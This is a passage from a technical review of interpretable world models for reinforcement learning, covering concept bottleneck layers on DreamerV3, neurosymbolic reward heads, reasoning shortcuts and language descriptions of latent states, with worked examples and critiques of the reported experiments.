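The Concept Bottleneck World Model (CBWM) places a concept layer between a Dreamer agent's latent state and all of its prediction heads. In the Georgia Tech doctoral thesis *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) built the model on DreamerV3 and tested it on a simulated robot arm.

Balloch mainly wanted agents to adapt faster, and readable predictions were a second benefit. Training a network on a new task changes weights that also serve other purposes, so the network can lose knowledge that is still correct. His example is a drone that can follow cars and then has to follow other drones. Retraining would probably damage its representation of roads, even though roads haven't changed. Earlier in the thesis, he tried WorldCloner, a symbolic world model that changes only the rules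 that have become wrong. With CBWM, he tried to get similar protection in a neural network by tying separate parts of it to separate concepts.

### Two vectors for every concept

One number per concept would not be enough here. With 20 yes-or-no concepts such as "mug present", the layer could take about a million different values (2²⁰), and none of them would specify where the mug is. The decoder could not draw a mug that moves. Balloch therefore uses a concept embedding layer, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced for image classifiers. It gives each concept a short vector of m numbers:

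```
vᵢ⁺ = φᵢ⁺(h, z)                       active vector, for "present"
vᵢ⁻ = φᵢ⁻(h, z)                       inactive vector, for "absent"
pᵢ  = sigmoid( a · [vᵢ⁺, vᵢ⁻] + b )   probability that concept i is present
wᵢ  = pᵢ vᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ) vᵢ⁻           the concept's embedding
w   = [ w₁, …, w_k, w_k+1 ]           what the heads receive
```

In CBWM, φᵢ⁺ and φᵢ⁻ are small networks that read both parts of the latent state. The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The final entry, w_k+1, is the residual channel, which belongs to no concept and has the same length m as the other entries.

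Take m = 2 and a frame with a mug on the left of the table. Suppose the active vector is (2.0, 0.6), the inactive vector is (−1.0, 0.2) and p is 0.9. The embedding is then

```
0.9 · (2.0, 0.6) + 0.1 · (−1.0, 0.2) = (1.7, 0.56)
```

To indicate that there is no mug, a person sets p to 0, and the embedding becomes (−1.0, 0.2). If the mug is on the right instead and the active vector is (2.0, −0.6), p can still be 0.9, which makes the embedding (1.7, −0.52). The embedding's second number encodes the mug's position, which the decoder needs, but a person who looks only at the probabilities will not see it.

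The layer has m(k + 1) numbers. With k = 20 concepts and vectors of length m = 16, that is 336 numbers, 16 of them in the residual channel. This is far narrower than DreamerV3's latent state, though much wider than a layer of 20 probabilities.

The extra width helps accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared embeddings with one-number concepts on several classification tasks and found gains of up to 45 per cent. The largest gain was on a synthetic task whose labels leave out information needed for the answer. On face images, with only six concepts for 256 classes, the embedding model beat a network without concepts by 5 per cent.

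The gain may come from leakage. In another test, they trained on 28 of the 112 attributes in a bird dataset, then used a simple linear model to predict the other 84 from the finished layer, with 94.3 per cent accuracy. They took this as a sign that the embeddings are meaningful. It may be, but it also suggests that the vectors for the 28 named attributes carry a good deal of information about others, which this report counts as leakage.

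Embeddings also don't reliably make up for a concept that the designer forgot. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests concept models on synthetic images of robots, with a known concept, foot shape, missing from the list. The embedding model encoded foot shape but made little use of it. Even after perfect corrections to the listed concepts, neither this model nor two others that pass extra image information to the final predictor did better than an ordinary network.

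### The loss, term by term

The unlabelled embedding and its loss match a design that Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) developed for image generators in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*. They argued that no list of concepts could cover everything in a picture of a face. Three kinds of generator produced images about as good with the full layer as without it. With the layer, they scored between 8.2 and 9.3 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, and each score was within 0.2 of the same generator's score without the layer. When the researchers removed the unlabelled embedding from one generator, its score rose to 44.1.

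CBWM trains everything together on this loss:

```
L_total = L_task + β_con · L_con + β_orth · L_orth

L_task  = Σₜ ( L_obs + L_rew + L_dis + β_KL · L_KL )
L_con   = − Σᵢ [ cᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ]
L_orth  = (1/k) Σᵢ | cos(wᵢ, w_k+1) |
```

Here cᵢ is 1 if concept i is present and 0 if absent, and the β's are weights set by the designer. L_orth is written for a single frame, and training sums it over the batch. Balloch prints only the first half of L_con but describes the loss as binary cross-entropy, which has both halves. An implementation needs the second half, because without it a layer that always output "present" would have an L_con of zero.

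| Term | What it measures | What it is there to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| L_obs | Error in the reconstructed image | The state loses objects that have no effect on reward |
| L_rew | Error in the predicted reward | The policy trains on wrong rewards |
| L_dis | Error in whether the episode continues | Imagined rollouts run past the real end, or stop early |
| L_KL | Gap between posterior and prior state | Imagined states stop resembling those inferred from real frames |
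| L_con | Error in the concept probabilities | The unit called "mug" comes to stand for something else |
| L_orth | Alignment of each concept's embedding with the residual | The residual channel repeats what the concepts contain |

The last two terms are new. Ismail and colleagues introduced L_orth because a residual that merely transforms the known concepts makes the output hard to control. If someone overwrites the "mug" concept but the residual still encodes the mug, the decoder may generate it anyway.

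But L_orth compares directions, and two vectors can be at right angles and still hold the same information. The mug's embedding from above is (1.7, 0.56). If the residual is (0.56, −1.7), their cosine is zero, since 1.7 × 0.56 − 0.56 × 1.7 = 0, and so is the penalty. But this residual is the embedding rotated by 90 degrees, so a decoder could recover the mug's embedding from it completely. Averaging over concepts weakens the penalty further. If the residual copies one of 20 embeddings exactly and is perpendicular to the other 19, the penalty is only 0.05.

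The formula also allows the concepts to overlap with each other, because it only compares each concept with the residual. "Mug" and "bowl" could have parallel embeddings without penalty, although Balloch writes that the term pushes concepts apart.

It seems to help in practice. Ismail and colleagues measured how often switching a concept on made it appear in the generated image. For one of their generators, this worked in 25.6 per cent of cases with all parts in place, 19.9 per cent without the orthogonality loss, 16.5 per cent without the residual, and 11.0 per cent without the concept loss.

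### What does the transition read?

The most important design question for a world model is whether the concept layer also feeds the transition, and Balloch's thesis does not settle it. The thesis explicitly states that the layer takes h and z as input and sends its output to the prediction modules and the policy. The actor therefore depends on the concept layer too, which other designs do not require. One overview sentence says that the part of the network after the layer "predicts future states and rewards", which would place the transition after the concept layer. However, the introduction to the same chapter lists only reward, discount and observation prediction as passing through the concepts. Neither passage states what the sequence model takes as input when it computes the next h.

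At least three arrangements would fit the name:

```
A   hₜ₊₁ = seq(hₜ, zₜ, aₜ)     the transition ignores the concept layer
B   hₜ₊₁ = seq(hₜ, wₜ, aₜ)     it reads the layer, and h as well
C   hₜ₊₁ = seq(wₜ, aₜ)         it reads only the layer
```

A is the standard Dreamer transition, which *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) gives in the same form. CBWM probably uses it too, but this is a guess based on Balloch starting from an existing DreamerV3 implementation and describing no change to the recurrent part.

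Under A, a mug deleted from the concept layer reappears at the next imagined step, as the overwritten paddle height did in Pong. The edit can affect later steps only if it makes the actor choose a different action. Under C, the deletion can last. Under B, the sequence model receives "no mug" from the layer while the old h still contains one, so whether the deletion lasts depends on training.

"Driven by concepts" means different things under A and C. Under A, the heads and the actor receive the state only through the concept layer, but the way the model predicts the next state, such as a gripper dropping a mug, is as opaque as in any Dreamer agent. Under C, the model would also use the concepts and the residual to predict the next state.

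A does have the advantage that its concept layer doesn't restrict what information the transition can carry, although it can make the reward prediction worse. Under C, anything missing from the layer becomes a transition error, and by the simulation lemma, transition errors can distort long-run value estimates far more than reward errors can. A designer might reasonably choose A for that reason, but should then describe it as a concept layer on the heads.

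Only designers who train the world model from scratch have this choice. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) adds a concept layer to existing image generators to avoid retraining them. Adding a concept layer to a trained Dreamer model in the same way would give arrangement A, unless the designer also retrained the transition.

The ambiguity is easy to resolve in a working model by overwriting one concept at one step and decoding the next ten steps. The sequence of actions is held fixed so that the actor can't respond to the edit. If the old value returns at once, the transition is not using the edited concept.

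### Training on robot demonstrations

Balloch trained CBWM in three stages. The first used LIBERO-90, a collection of human demonstrations of 90 tasks in which a simulated arm picks something up and puts it somewhere else. Each task has 50 demonstrations of at least 120 frames, for a total of 4,500 demonstrations and at least 540,000 frames. This stage used images of 64 by 64 pixels and made five passes through the data.

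Expert demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a world model trained only on them may predict a successful grasp even when the arm misses the handle. Balloch therefore recorded ten more sequences per task in which the arm moved at random. These cover only a small part of what an arm can do, but they add some examples of bad actions near the starting position, where an untrained policy operates. He also shifted the images by a few pixels at random to reduce overfitting.

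LIBERO has no concept labels, so Balloch derived them. Most record whether a given object, such as a bowl, cup or wine glass, is in the scene, and some record states such as "grasped". He chose the loss weights partly to keep concept accuracy above 80 per cent.

In the second stage, the agent learned one source task by reinforcement learning in Robosuite, a robot simulator. In the third, the task changed and the agent had to adapt. The thesis describes three base scenes and eight variants. In one scene, the arm first has to put a bottle of tomato sauce into a basket. In the variants, it must fetch milk or butter instead, or deal with a plate that is in the way.

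The lengths of the last two stages are unclear. The diagram of the procedure gives 10 million steps for the source task and 1 million for adaptation, but the description of the experiments gives 500,000 steps of fine-tuning, and the caption of the adaptation curves refers to final performance after 10 million. These may be different runs. Anyone reproducing the result has to establish the adaptation length first, because an agent that adapts faster over 500,000 steps might have no advantage left after 10 million.

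### What 91.9 per cent accuracy tells us

After the first stage, the model's concept predictions were right 91.9 per cent of the time on held-out demonstrations, averaged over all concepts. Accuracy was above 75 per cent for most individual concepts. This is a respectable result, given that some objects are small at this resolution and other objects partly or completely hide them. It shows that one can train this kind of concept layer on robot video.

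How good this accuracy is depends on how well a model could do by guessing. If an object appears in 9 of the 90 tasks, a model that always answers "absent" is right about 90 per cent of the time. Balloch doesn't report such a baseline. A score like F1 would be easier to interpret because it gives no credit for correctly reporting absent objects.

The more serious problem for a world model is that presence labels hardly change. A bowl that is on the table when the episode starts is nearly always there when it ends. The model can predict such a concept one step or a hundred steps ahead just by copying its current value. High accuracy on these labels is therefore no evidence that the concepts capture what happens when the arm moves.

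Average accuracy can hide poor predictions of the concepts that change. Suppose 18 of 20 concepts never change within an episode and two do, say "grasped" and "mug in microwave". If the model gets 95 per cent on each unchanging concept and 64 per cent on each changing one, the average is (18 × 95 + 2 × 64)/20 = 91.9 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the published average would look the same.

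*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (2026) avoids the problem by scoring the two groups separately. In its grid puzzles, walls and goals count as static, and the agent and doors count as dynamic. Each group gets one F1 score for states inferred from real frames and others for imagined states. The separation mattered in one puzzle, where the encoder identified the rocks and the goal perfectly but got the agent's position wrong. CBWM needs the same separate scoring, especially for imagined states, because the policy trains on them.

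The evidence on image quality is weaker. Balloch looked at reconstructed images and judged that the important objects were clearly there, with some differences from the originals, but he reports no pixel error or other score. A person looking at the images would notice a missing bowl, but probably not a gripper two pixels too far to the left, which could decide whether a predicted grasp succeeds. Comparing decoded rollouts with real video over more and more steps would also have been useful, since a layer that reduces image quality only slightly at one step may reduce it more at the fifteenth.

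### Did the concepts help the agent adapt?

Balloch compared CBWM with two stripped-down versions. BWM has the same layer but neither the concept loss nor the orthogonality loss, so its embeddings have no assigned meaning. BWM+O adds the orthogonality loss only. The result depended on what had changed:

| What changed between tasks | Example | CBWM against BWM and BWM+O |
|---|---|---|
| The object to pick up | Milk in place of tomato sauce | Adapted better |
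| Obstacles around it | A cabinet blocks the way to a bowl | Adapted better |
| Where the object starts | The sauce is farther away | About the same |
| Where the arm starts | Closer to the object or farther from it | About the same |

This pattern is the chapter's best evidence that the concepts themselves helped. They label which objects are present but not their positions, and the benefit appeared when objects changed but not when positions did. If CBWM were just a better-tuned network, we would expect it to do better in all four rows. Balloch draws the same conclusion and suggests that location concepts may be needed for the other cases. However, he describes these differences only in words, and the learning curves average over all tasks, so we can't see how large the gaps were or how much they varied between runs.

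CBWM's advantage may instead come entirely from extra information, and not from passing predictions through a concept layer. It received correct concept labels from the simulator throughout, including while it adapted to the new task, and the two other models never received any. Comparing CBWM with a version of DreamerV3 that predicts the same concepts in a side branch, whose output feeds nothing else, would separate the two explanations. Balloch argues that such a branch would not help adaptation, but his baselines do not include one. For someone deciding whether to build a concept layer, this comparison matters most, because a side branch is easier to add and does not restrict the other heads.

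BWM+O, which had no concept labels, also learned faster than BWM on the averaged curves, though with high variance. Some of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the residual separate from the other embeddings, regardless of what those embeddings represent.

Balloch lists plain DreamerV3 as a baseline for measuring how the layer affects performance, but the adaptation results cover only the three models that have the layer. This makes it hard to check the thesis's claim that CBWM has little or no effect on overall performance. BWM can't serve as the baseline instead, because it also has the narrow layer and would share any loss that the layer causes.

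To see whether knowledge survived adaptation, Balloch also measured the cosine similarity between each concept's embeddings before and after adaptation. CBWM's embeddings changed least, and those that did change tended to belong to concepts involved in the new task. BWM+O's embeddings also stayed fairly stable.

A stable embedding is not quite the same as preserved knowledge. An embedding that never changed in any situation would have a cosine of 1 and carry no information. Conversely, if an embedding changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the heads swap the matching weights, the cosine is 0 but every prediction stays the same. BWM's embeddings also never stood for particular concepts, so for BWM the comparison only shows that an unnamed vector moved. Testing how accurately each adapted model still predicts on the source task would measure preserved knowledge more directly.

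### One intervention, shown in pictures

One of the chapter's three hypotheses is that overwriting a concept will change the predictions that depend on it. The results section contains no measurement of this, but an appendix has a single example from a kitchen scene. When Balloch set "moka pot" to zero, the pots faded from the decoded image, and when he set "pan" to one, a pan faded in.

This shows that the decoder can respond to the concept layer, which it could not do if the concepts were only read out on a side branch. It does not show how often an edit works, whether other objects stay unchanged, or whether the predicted reward also changes. Because the pictures show only one moment, they are consistent with all three arrangements of the transition.

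The two edits also differ because the pan was absent from the original frame. During training, the decoder's feedback to an active vector is multiplied by p. In frames with no pan, p is close to 0, so this feedback hardly trains the pan's active vector. If a person then sets p to 1, the decoder receives a vector of a kind it has almost never decoded, and it has to place the pan somewhere although nothing in the scene determines where.

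Correcting a mistake is easier. If the pan is present but the model has given it a probability of 0.1, its active vector has already been trained on many similar frames. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues made their classifiers gain considerably more from such corrections by using RandInt, which replaces each predicted probability with the true label a quarter of the time during training. But RandInt inserts only true values. It never switches on an absent object, so it does not directly train a world model for the "what if" questions an overseer might ask.

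Results from image generators suggest that such edits often fail. For each concept, Ismail and colleagues took 1,000 generated images that a classifier had judged to lack it, switched the concept on, and ran the classifier again. Their variational autoencoder is the closest to Dreamer's image model, and its concept layer sits directly before the decoder. On faces with eight concepts, its edits worked in 16.3 per cent of cases, compared with 5.9 per cent for a standard conditional autoencoder. Convincing examples would therefore be easy to find even though most edits failed.

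CBWM may well do better, since a pan is more distinct than a facial attribute. A designer can test this in a simulator, which can render the same kitchen with and without the pan. The second image shows what the edited prediction should look like, so the designer can use such pairs to score the edits and to train the active vector on the cases that ordinary training leaves out.

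## Predicting reward and termination from symbols alone

As the Pong example showed, predicting the reward usually takes far fewer concepts than redrawing the whole image. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) builds on this difference with its Neurosymbolic World Model (NeSy-WM), which keeps DreamerV3's encoder, transition and decoder and replaces only the reward and continue heads. Both new heads predict from a few concept variables, which the paper calls symbols, such as the agent's coordinates.

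The purpose is to reuse one world model for several tasks. A Dreamer agent that has learned to reach one room of a building has a transition model that would also serve for the other rooms. But its reward head still rewards the first room, and nobody can edit that network by hand to reward another. In a NeSy-WM, the designer writes the reward as an explicit function of the symbols and can later swap in a different function. This only works if the old and new rewards depend on the same symbols and the environment still responds to actions in the same way. (Hernandez Cano, Perroni-Scharf and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic World Models for Sequential Decision Making*, use nearly the same name for a different method, which models the environment as a finite-state machine.)

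### From symbol probabilities to a reward

A small network reads h and z and outputs a probability for every value of each symbol. The reward head then sums over all possible symbolic states c:

```
P(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ)  =  Σ_c  P(rₜ | c) · P(c | hₜ, zₜ)
```

The first factor is the reward function, which the designer supplies. Training affects only the second.

Suppose an agent in a grid gets a reward of 1 in the goal cell, at column 4 and row 2, and 0 everywhere else. If the network gives column 4 a probability of 0.9 and row 2 a probability of 0.8, the predicted reward probability is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, because only one symbolic state earns the reward. The continue head computes the same sum with a function that specifies which states end the episode.

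Multiplying the two numbers assumes that column and row are independent given the latent state, which may not hold. If the agent is equally likely to be at (1, 1) or (3, 3), separate distributions for column and row give a quarter of the probability to each of four cells, including (1, 3) and (3, 1), where the agent cannot be. Sampling z may determine the cell before the symbol network reads the state, but the design does not guarantee this.

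For continuous positions, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation per coordinate, and the reward probability is the share of the resulting bell curves that lies inside the goal area. This probability depends heavily on the standard deviation. With the mean in the centre of a square goal, it is 0.47 if the standard deviation is half the square's width and 0.91 if the standard deviation is a quarter of the width.

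The calculation is differentiable, so reward errors train the symbol network and, through it, h and z. If the agent received the reward in the grid example, the loss is −ln 0.72 ≈ 0.33, and raising either probability reduces it. Because the reward function is fixed, it can't learn to decode extra information hidden in the symbols, as a learned reward head could. This removes one route for leakage, although the symbols can still have the wrong meaning.

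### Moving the goal

Suppose the rest of the probability in the example lies on column 3 (0.1) and row 3 (0.2). The designer can now move the goal by changing two numbers in the reward function:

| Goal (column, row) | Calculation | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 2), the training goal | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.72 |
| (4, 3) | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.18 |
| (3, 2) | 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.08 |
| (3, 3) | 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.02 |

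None of the network's weights change. The new reward can also cover several cells, and a reward for being anywhere in column 4 would give 0.9. The continue function has to change along with the reward, because otherwise imagined episodes would still stop at the old goal and continue past the new one.

### Labels for all states, some or none

A new goal works only if each symbol represents the concept it is named after. Tamassia and colleagues compare three amounts of labelling. With full supervision, the simulator supplies the true symbols for every state in the training data, and the loss includes an extra term, −ln P(true c | h, z). With partial supervision, this term applies only in selected states, as if a building had position sensors in a few places. With no supervision, the rewards and continuation flags are the only evidence about what the symbols should be.

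Partial labels can lead to collapse, in which the network outputs one of the labelled symbols everywhere. For example, an environment might have four rooms, with labels only at their centres and a training goal at the centre of the top-right room. In an unlabelled cell of the bottom-left room, the losses require only that the symbols don't match the training goal. The network can therefore output "centre of the bottom-left room" for every cell in that room without increasing the losses. If the designer then moves the goal to that centre, the model predicts a reward throughout the room, and a new policy learns to stop at the door.

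As a remedy, Tamassia and colleagues add a term that favours uncertainty:

```
L_ent = − β_ent · (1/M) Σⱼ  H[ P(cⱼ | h, z) ] / ln |Cⱼ|
```

Here M is the number of symbols, |Cⱼ| is the number of values symbol j can take, and H is entropy. The fraction is 0 when the prediction is fully certain and 1 when it is uniform. With seven columns and seven rows, a uniform prediction gives each cell a probability of 1/49, so an unlabelled cell produces a false reward of about 0.02 instead of the 1 that a collapsed model would predict. In labelled cells, the label loss counteracts this and keeps the prediction sharp, provided β_ent is small enough.

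Small false rewards can still add up. Suppose every unlabelled cell gives a 1/49 chance of reward and of the episode ending. At DreamerV3's discount of 0.997, wandering among such cells forever is worth about 0.87, not far below the 0.94 for a goal 20 steps away. The entropy term also prevents an overseer from reading the agent's position wherever the prediction is close to uniform.

### How the right reward can come from the wrong symbols

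Without concept labels, a model can have a worse problem than collapse, called a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a solution that fits the training labels as well as any model could, but whose concepts don't match the true ones. Longer training can't remove a shortcut, because the loss is already as low as it can go.

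*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian always stops correctly. The error becomes dangerous when the car gets a new rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency if no pedestrians are on the street. The network may then report pedestrians as a red light only, and in an emergency the car would drive at them. A NeSy-WM has the same structure, with a fixed rule, learned symbols and later a new rule.

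The 2023 paper also shows how to count shortcuts by listing every mapping from true concept values to reported ones and keeping those that give the right label for each training example. In a 3 × 3 grid with one goal, the goal cell must map to itself, while each of the other eight cells can map to any of the eight non-goal cells. So 8⁸, or 16,777,216, mappings predict every reward correctly, but only one of them has the intended meaning. Concept labels for the goal and three other cells reduce this to 8⁵ = 32,768 mappings, and labelling every cell except one non-goal cell still leaves eight.

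These numbers are what the loss permits, and training may produce better results. Neighbouring positions look alike, so a network with enough labelled positions might well get the ones between them right. But Marconato and colleagues warn in their overview that a sufficiently flexible network can fit all the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong.

A NeSy-WM's decoder reconstructs images from h and z rather than from the symbols, so reconstruction doesn't prevent two cells from sharing a symbol. If the decoder had only the symbols as input, each cell would need its own, and the number of possible mappings in the 3 × 3 grid would fall to 8! = 40,320. The agent's movement doesn't constrain the symbols either. Requiring the reported position to change by at most one cell per step would exclude many of the remaining mappings, and Tamassia and colleagues suggest temporal constraints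 of this kind as future work.

Shortcuts turn up readily in experiments. In one of the tasks in the 2023 paper, a network sees two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum, with 16 of the 100 possible pairs in the training data. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives a simple example of what can go wrong in this task: the network can report 8 and 2 for every pair that sums to 10. Marconato and colleagues tested three methods for combining a network with the rule of addition. Without extra help, the methods scored between 85 and 99 out of 100 on the sums (measured by F1) but almost nothing on the digits:

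| Added to training | Digit score, DeepProbLog | Digit score, Semantic Loss | Digit score, Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Both | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |

These results give some support to combining partial labels with an entropy term, as a NeSy-WM does, but the two entropy terms differ. The one in these experiments spreads predictions over the whole dataset, so a network can satisfy it and still be certain about each image. The term in a NeSy-WM favours uncertainty about every state. Its stated inspiration is *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), which trains several concept networks to find different shortcuts and averages their predictions. The average is uncertain only about concepts on which the networks disagree. A plain entropy penalty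 is cruder because it lowers confidence everywhere and relies on labels to restore it.

In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) gave reinforcement learning agents a rule such as "visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order" without telling them what the objects look like. The agents had to learn this from the rewards. A single reward at the end would have taught them little, because any of the three objects can come last, so Umili and colleagues also rewarded intermediate progress. Even then, of the 3,125 mappings for five symbols, an average of 27 fitted every possible episode in the first group of tasks and 6 in a harder group, including the correct mapping.

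The agents nevertheless earned almost as much reward as agents that knew the symbols from the start, so a high return is poor evidence that the symbols are right. If the pickaxe and the gem have the same role in a task, swapping their symbols does no harm until the agent faces a new task where their roles differ.

### Two ways to act on a new reward

After the designer replaces the reward function, the agent needs new behaviour. One option is Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out action sequences in the world model from the current latent state, focuses on the promising ones, and picks an action. This needs no further training, but the agent has to search again before every move.

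The other option is to train a new actor and critic on imagined rollouts, as Dreamer does, with the world model frozen and the new functions in place. Training takes time but no new data, and afterwards the agent can act without searching.

An ordinary Dreamer agent can also adapt without visiting the new task, but someone must first relabel every stored frame with the reward it would have earned under that task, then train new reward and continue heads on this data.

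### Results on five tasks

Tamassia and colleagues tested NeSy-WMs on navigation and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Two of the navigation tasks use flat grids of four rooms (MiniGrid), with 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 cells per room, which the agent sees from above. The other two use three-dimensional buildings (MiniWorld), which the agent sees from its own position. In the larger MiniWorld version, the agent's steps are half as long and its turns half as large. In all four navigation tasks, the symbols are the agent's coordinates, and the agent gets a reward only when it reaches the centre of the top-right room. In Sokoban, the symbols are the boxes' coordinates, and the agent gets a reward only when all the boxes are on their targets.

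On these original tasks, the versions with full or partial labels mostly learned faster and more steadily than DreamerV3. The differences were clearest in the large grid and Sokoban, where DreamerV3 never converged on a good policy. In the large MiniWorld task, however, the partially labelled model took somewhat longer than DreamerV3. Tamassia and colleagues report these results as learning curves over three runs, without summary statistics.

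Labels seem to explain most of the gain. Without them, the NeSy-WM beat DreamerV3 on the small grid, but both failed on the large grid and Sokoban. With labels, the NeSy-WM learned just as well when reconstruction no longer shaped its latent state, while DreamerV3 failed badly without reconstruction, so predicting coordinates is evidently a strong training signal in itself. As with Balloch's concept layer, a comparison with a DreamerV3 that predicts the same labels in a side branch would show how much predicting reward and termination from the symbols adds.

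In the transfer tests, the goal moved to the centre of the bottom-left room, and the Sokoban boxes had new targets. The partial labels covered the centres of all four rooms and, in Sokoban, states with all the boxes on the old or new targets, so they always included the new goal. The results for partial labels therefore show transfer to a goal that the designer had labelled in advance, which is a weaker finding than transfer to any goal in the building.

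In the planning tests, the search could expand its tree 256 times per move. The easy, medium and hard versions differ in how far the agent starts from the goal or, in Sokoban, how many boxes it has to move. Each entry gives the successes in nine attempts, first with full and then with partial labels:

| Task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, small | 9, 9 | 9, 6 | 9, 6 |
| MiniGrid, large | 9, 9 | 9, 9 | 2, 4 |
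| MiniWorld, small | 7, 8 | 9, 9 | 6, 6 |
| MiniWorld, large | 8, 4 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Sokoban | 9, 9 | 9, 9 | 6, 6 |

Overall, 75.6 per cent of attempts succeeded with full labels and 69.6 per cent with partial labels. The same search succeeded in 79.3 per cent of attempts on a perfect simulator, so most of the failures probably come from the search and not from the learned model. With three actions, the tree of all sequences of up to five moves already has 363 nodes, and until the search finds a reward, it has little basis for choosing between branches. The successful plans were also often long. In the hard Sokoban task, they exceeded the best possible plan by 72.5 steps with full labels and by 21.8 with partial labels.

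Training a new policy in imagination worked better:

| Model | What it trains for the new task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NeSy-WM, full labels | Actor and critic | Adapts almost at once in all five tasks |
| NeSy-WM, partial labels | Actor and critic | Struggles only in the large MiniWorld task |
| NeSy-WM, no labels | Actor, critic, reward and continue heads, on relabelled data | Adapts in four of five |
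| DreamerV3, dynamics frozen | Actor, critic, reward and continue heads, on relabelled data | Fails in all five |
| DreamerV3, nothing frozen | The whole model, on relabelled data | Adapts only in the small grid |

The fairest comparison is between the unlabelled NeSy-WM and DreamerV3 with frozen dynamics, because both were originally trained without symbol labels and then learned from relabelled rewards. The large difference between them suggests that knowing the form of the reward helps even without symbol labels. However, the curves again come from three runs, and the experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the difference.

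All these transfers also depend on what the agent saw in the first task. An agent that quickly learns to walk to the top-right room collects few frames from elsewhere, so its transition model may be poor there. In the large grid and both MiniWorld tasks, Tamassia and colleagues began training with an exploration phase, which they also used for DreamerV3.

### What the symbols leave unexplained

The symbols determine the reward and the end of the episode, but not the transition or the image. In MiniGrid, the agent's coordinates determine the reward but aren't enough to predict its next coordinates, because the effect of "forward" depends on the direction the agent faces. In Sokoban, the symbols leave out the agent, so they aren't enough to predict which box will move next. The missing information is in h and z.

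An overseer can therefore see that the model predicts a reward because it places the agent in the goal cell, but not why it places the agent there. If the transition wrongly lets the agent pass through a wall, the coordinates will show the jump but not its cause. The transition remains unreadable, although by the simulation lemma its errors can do the most harm. The actor also reads h and z directly, so the policy is no easier to inspect than Dreamer's.

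Overwriting a coordinate can change the predicted reward and continuation flag at that step, but nothing else in the world model. The decoder still draws the agent in its old position, and the next latent state is unchanged. This separation makes some errors easy to detect, because if the decoded image shows the agent in one cell and the symbols place it in another, at least one of the two heads is wrong.

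The choice of symbols also limits which goals a designer can state. Coordinates alone cannot express "reach the centre of the room facing north", even though the latent state probably contains the agent's direction.

### Stating the goal in words

Language offers a much larger vocabulary. In *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, Barker and Leonetti (2026) present Somniloquy (sleep talking), which extends DreamerV3 with a translator that turns a sequence of latent states into a description of what happens in it. The translator is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It is trained with full supervision, and its labels are sentences generated by the narrator, a hand-written program with access to the simulator's true state.

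A text description of imagined states can provide the reward. For the goal "go to the red key", the translator describes the first imagined state, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. The first state at which the description contains the goal phrase earns a reward of 1, and the imagined episode ends there. Because the translator takes the whole sequence as input, a goal could in principle refer to events over several steps, whereas the reward function of a NeSy-WM uses only the current symbols. However, each imagined step requires generating a new description, while the grid example needed one multiplication.

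Barker and Leonetti tested this reward in a small grid world from the BabyAI suite. They trained the world model on 50,000 random steps without any reward, then froze it. Inside the model, they trained four new policies, each to go to a different object. After 100 policy updates, every policy reached its goal in all test episodes in the real environment. Policies whose reward head had learned from the true rewards did equally well, as did policies that got their reward at the end of the rollout regardless of when they had reached the object. The task was therefore too easy to separate the methods by final success, although the end-of-rollout reward slowed learning inside the model. The layout also stayed the same, so the results are little evidence of how the method would perform in new surroundings.

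To test the descriptions, Barker and Leonetti had the agent describe 16-step plans, carry them out, and compare each description with the narrator's account of what happened. They report high agreement in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, and somewhat lower and more variable agreement in AI2THOR, a simulated kitchen. They measured agreement with BLEU-4, which scores the overlap in runs of up to four words on a scale from 0 to 1. BLEU-4 is lenient for this purpose, since "I will go to the red key" scores 0.64 against "I will go to the blue key" even though the agent ends up at the wrong object. In a grid with random teleporters, the distribution of descriptions over 30 imagined rollouts only roughly matched the true probabilities.

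Letting the translation loss shape the latent state did not significantly change the return in Crafter and seemed to improve it in AI2THOR. This fits the NeSy-WM results, in which labels also helped the agent learn.

When a description turns out to be wrong, Barker and Leonetti can't tell whether the world model predicted the wrong events or the translator misdescribed the right ones. An overseer who relies on the description would need to know which. The translator is also a side branch, so a correct sentence doesn't show that the model used the facts in it. A policy trained on the translations does depend on them, and training rewards it for reaching any latent state that the translator wrongly describes as success. The perfect scores in BabyAI suggest that the policy didn't exploit such errors there, but a larger vocabulary and a longer search would create more opportunities to do so.

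## Running the transition on objects, rules or physical quantities

In a NeSy-WM, and probably in CBWM, the transition is still an ordinary neural network acting on h and z. Other models compute the next state from readable variables. Some apply explicit rules to named facts, some predict each object separately, and others put quantities such as position and speed into equations of motion. Depending on the model, the designer must supply in advance anything from a dozen annotated frames to a complete description of the environment's rules.

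### Rules that can change after one observation

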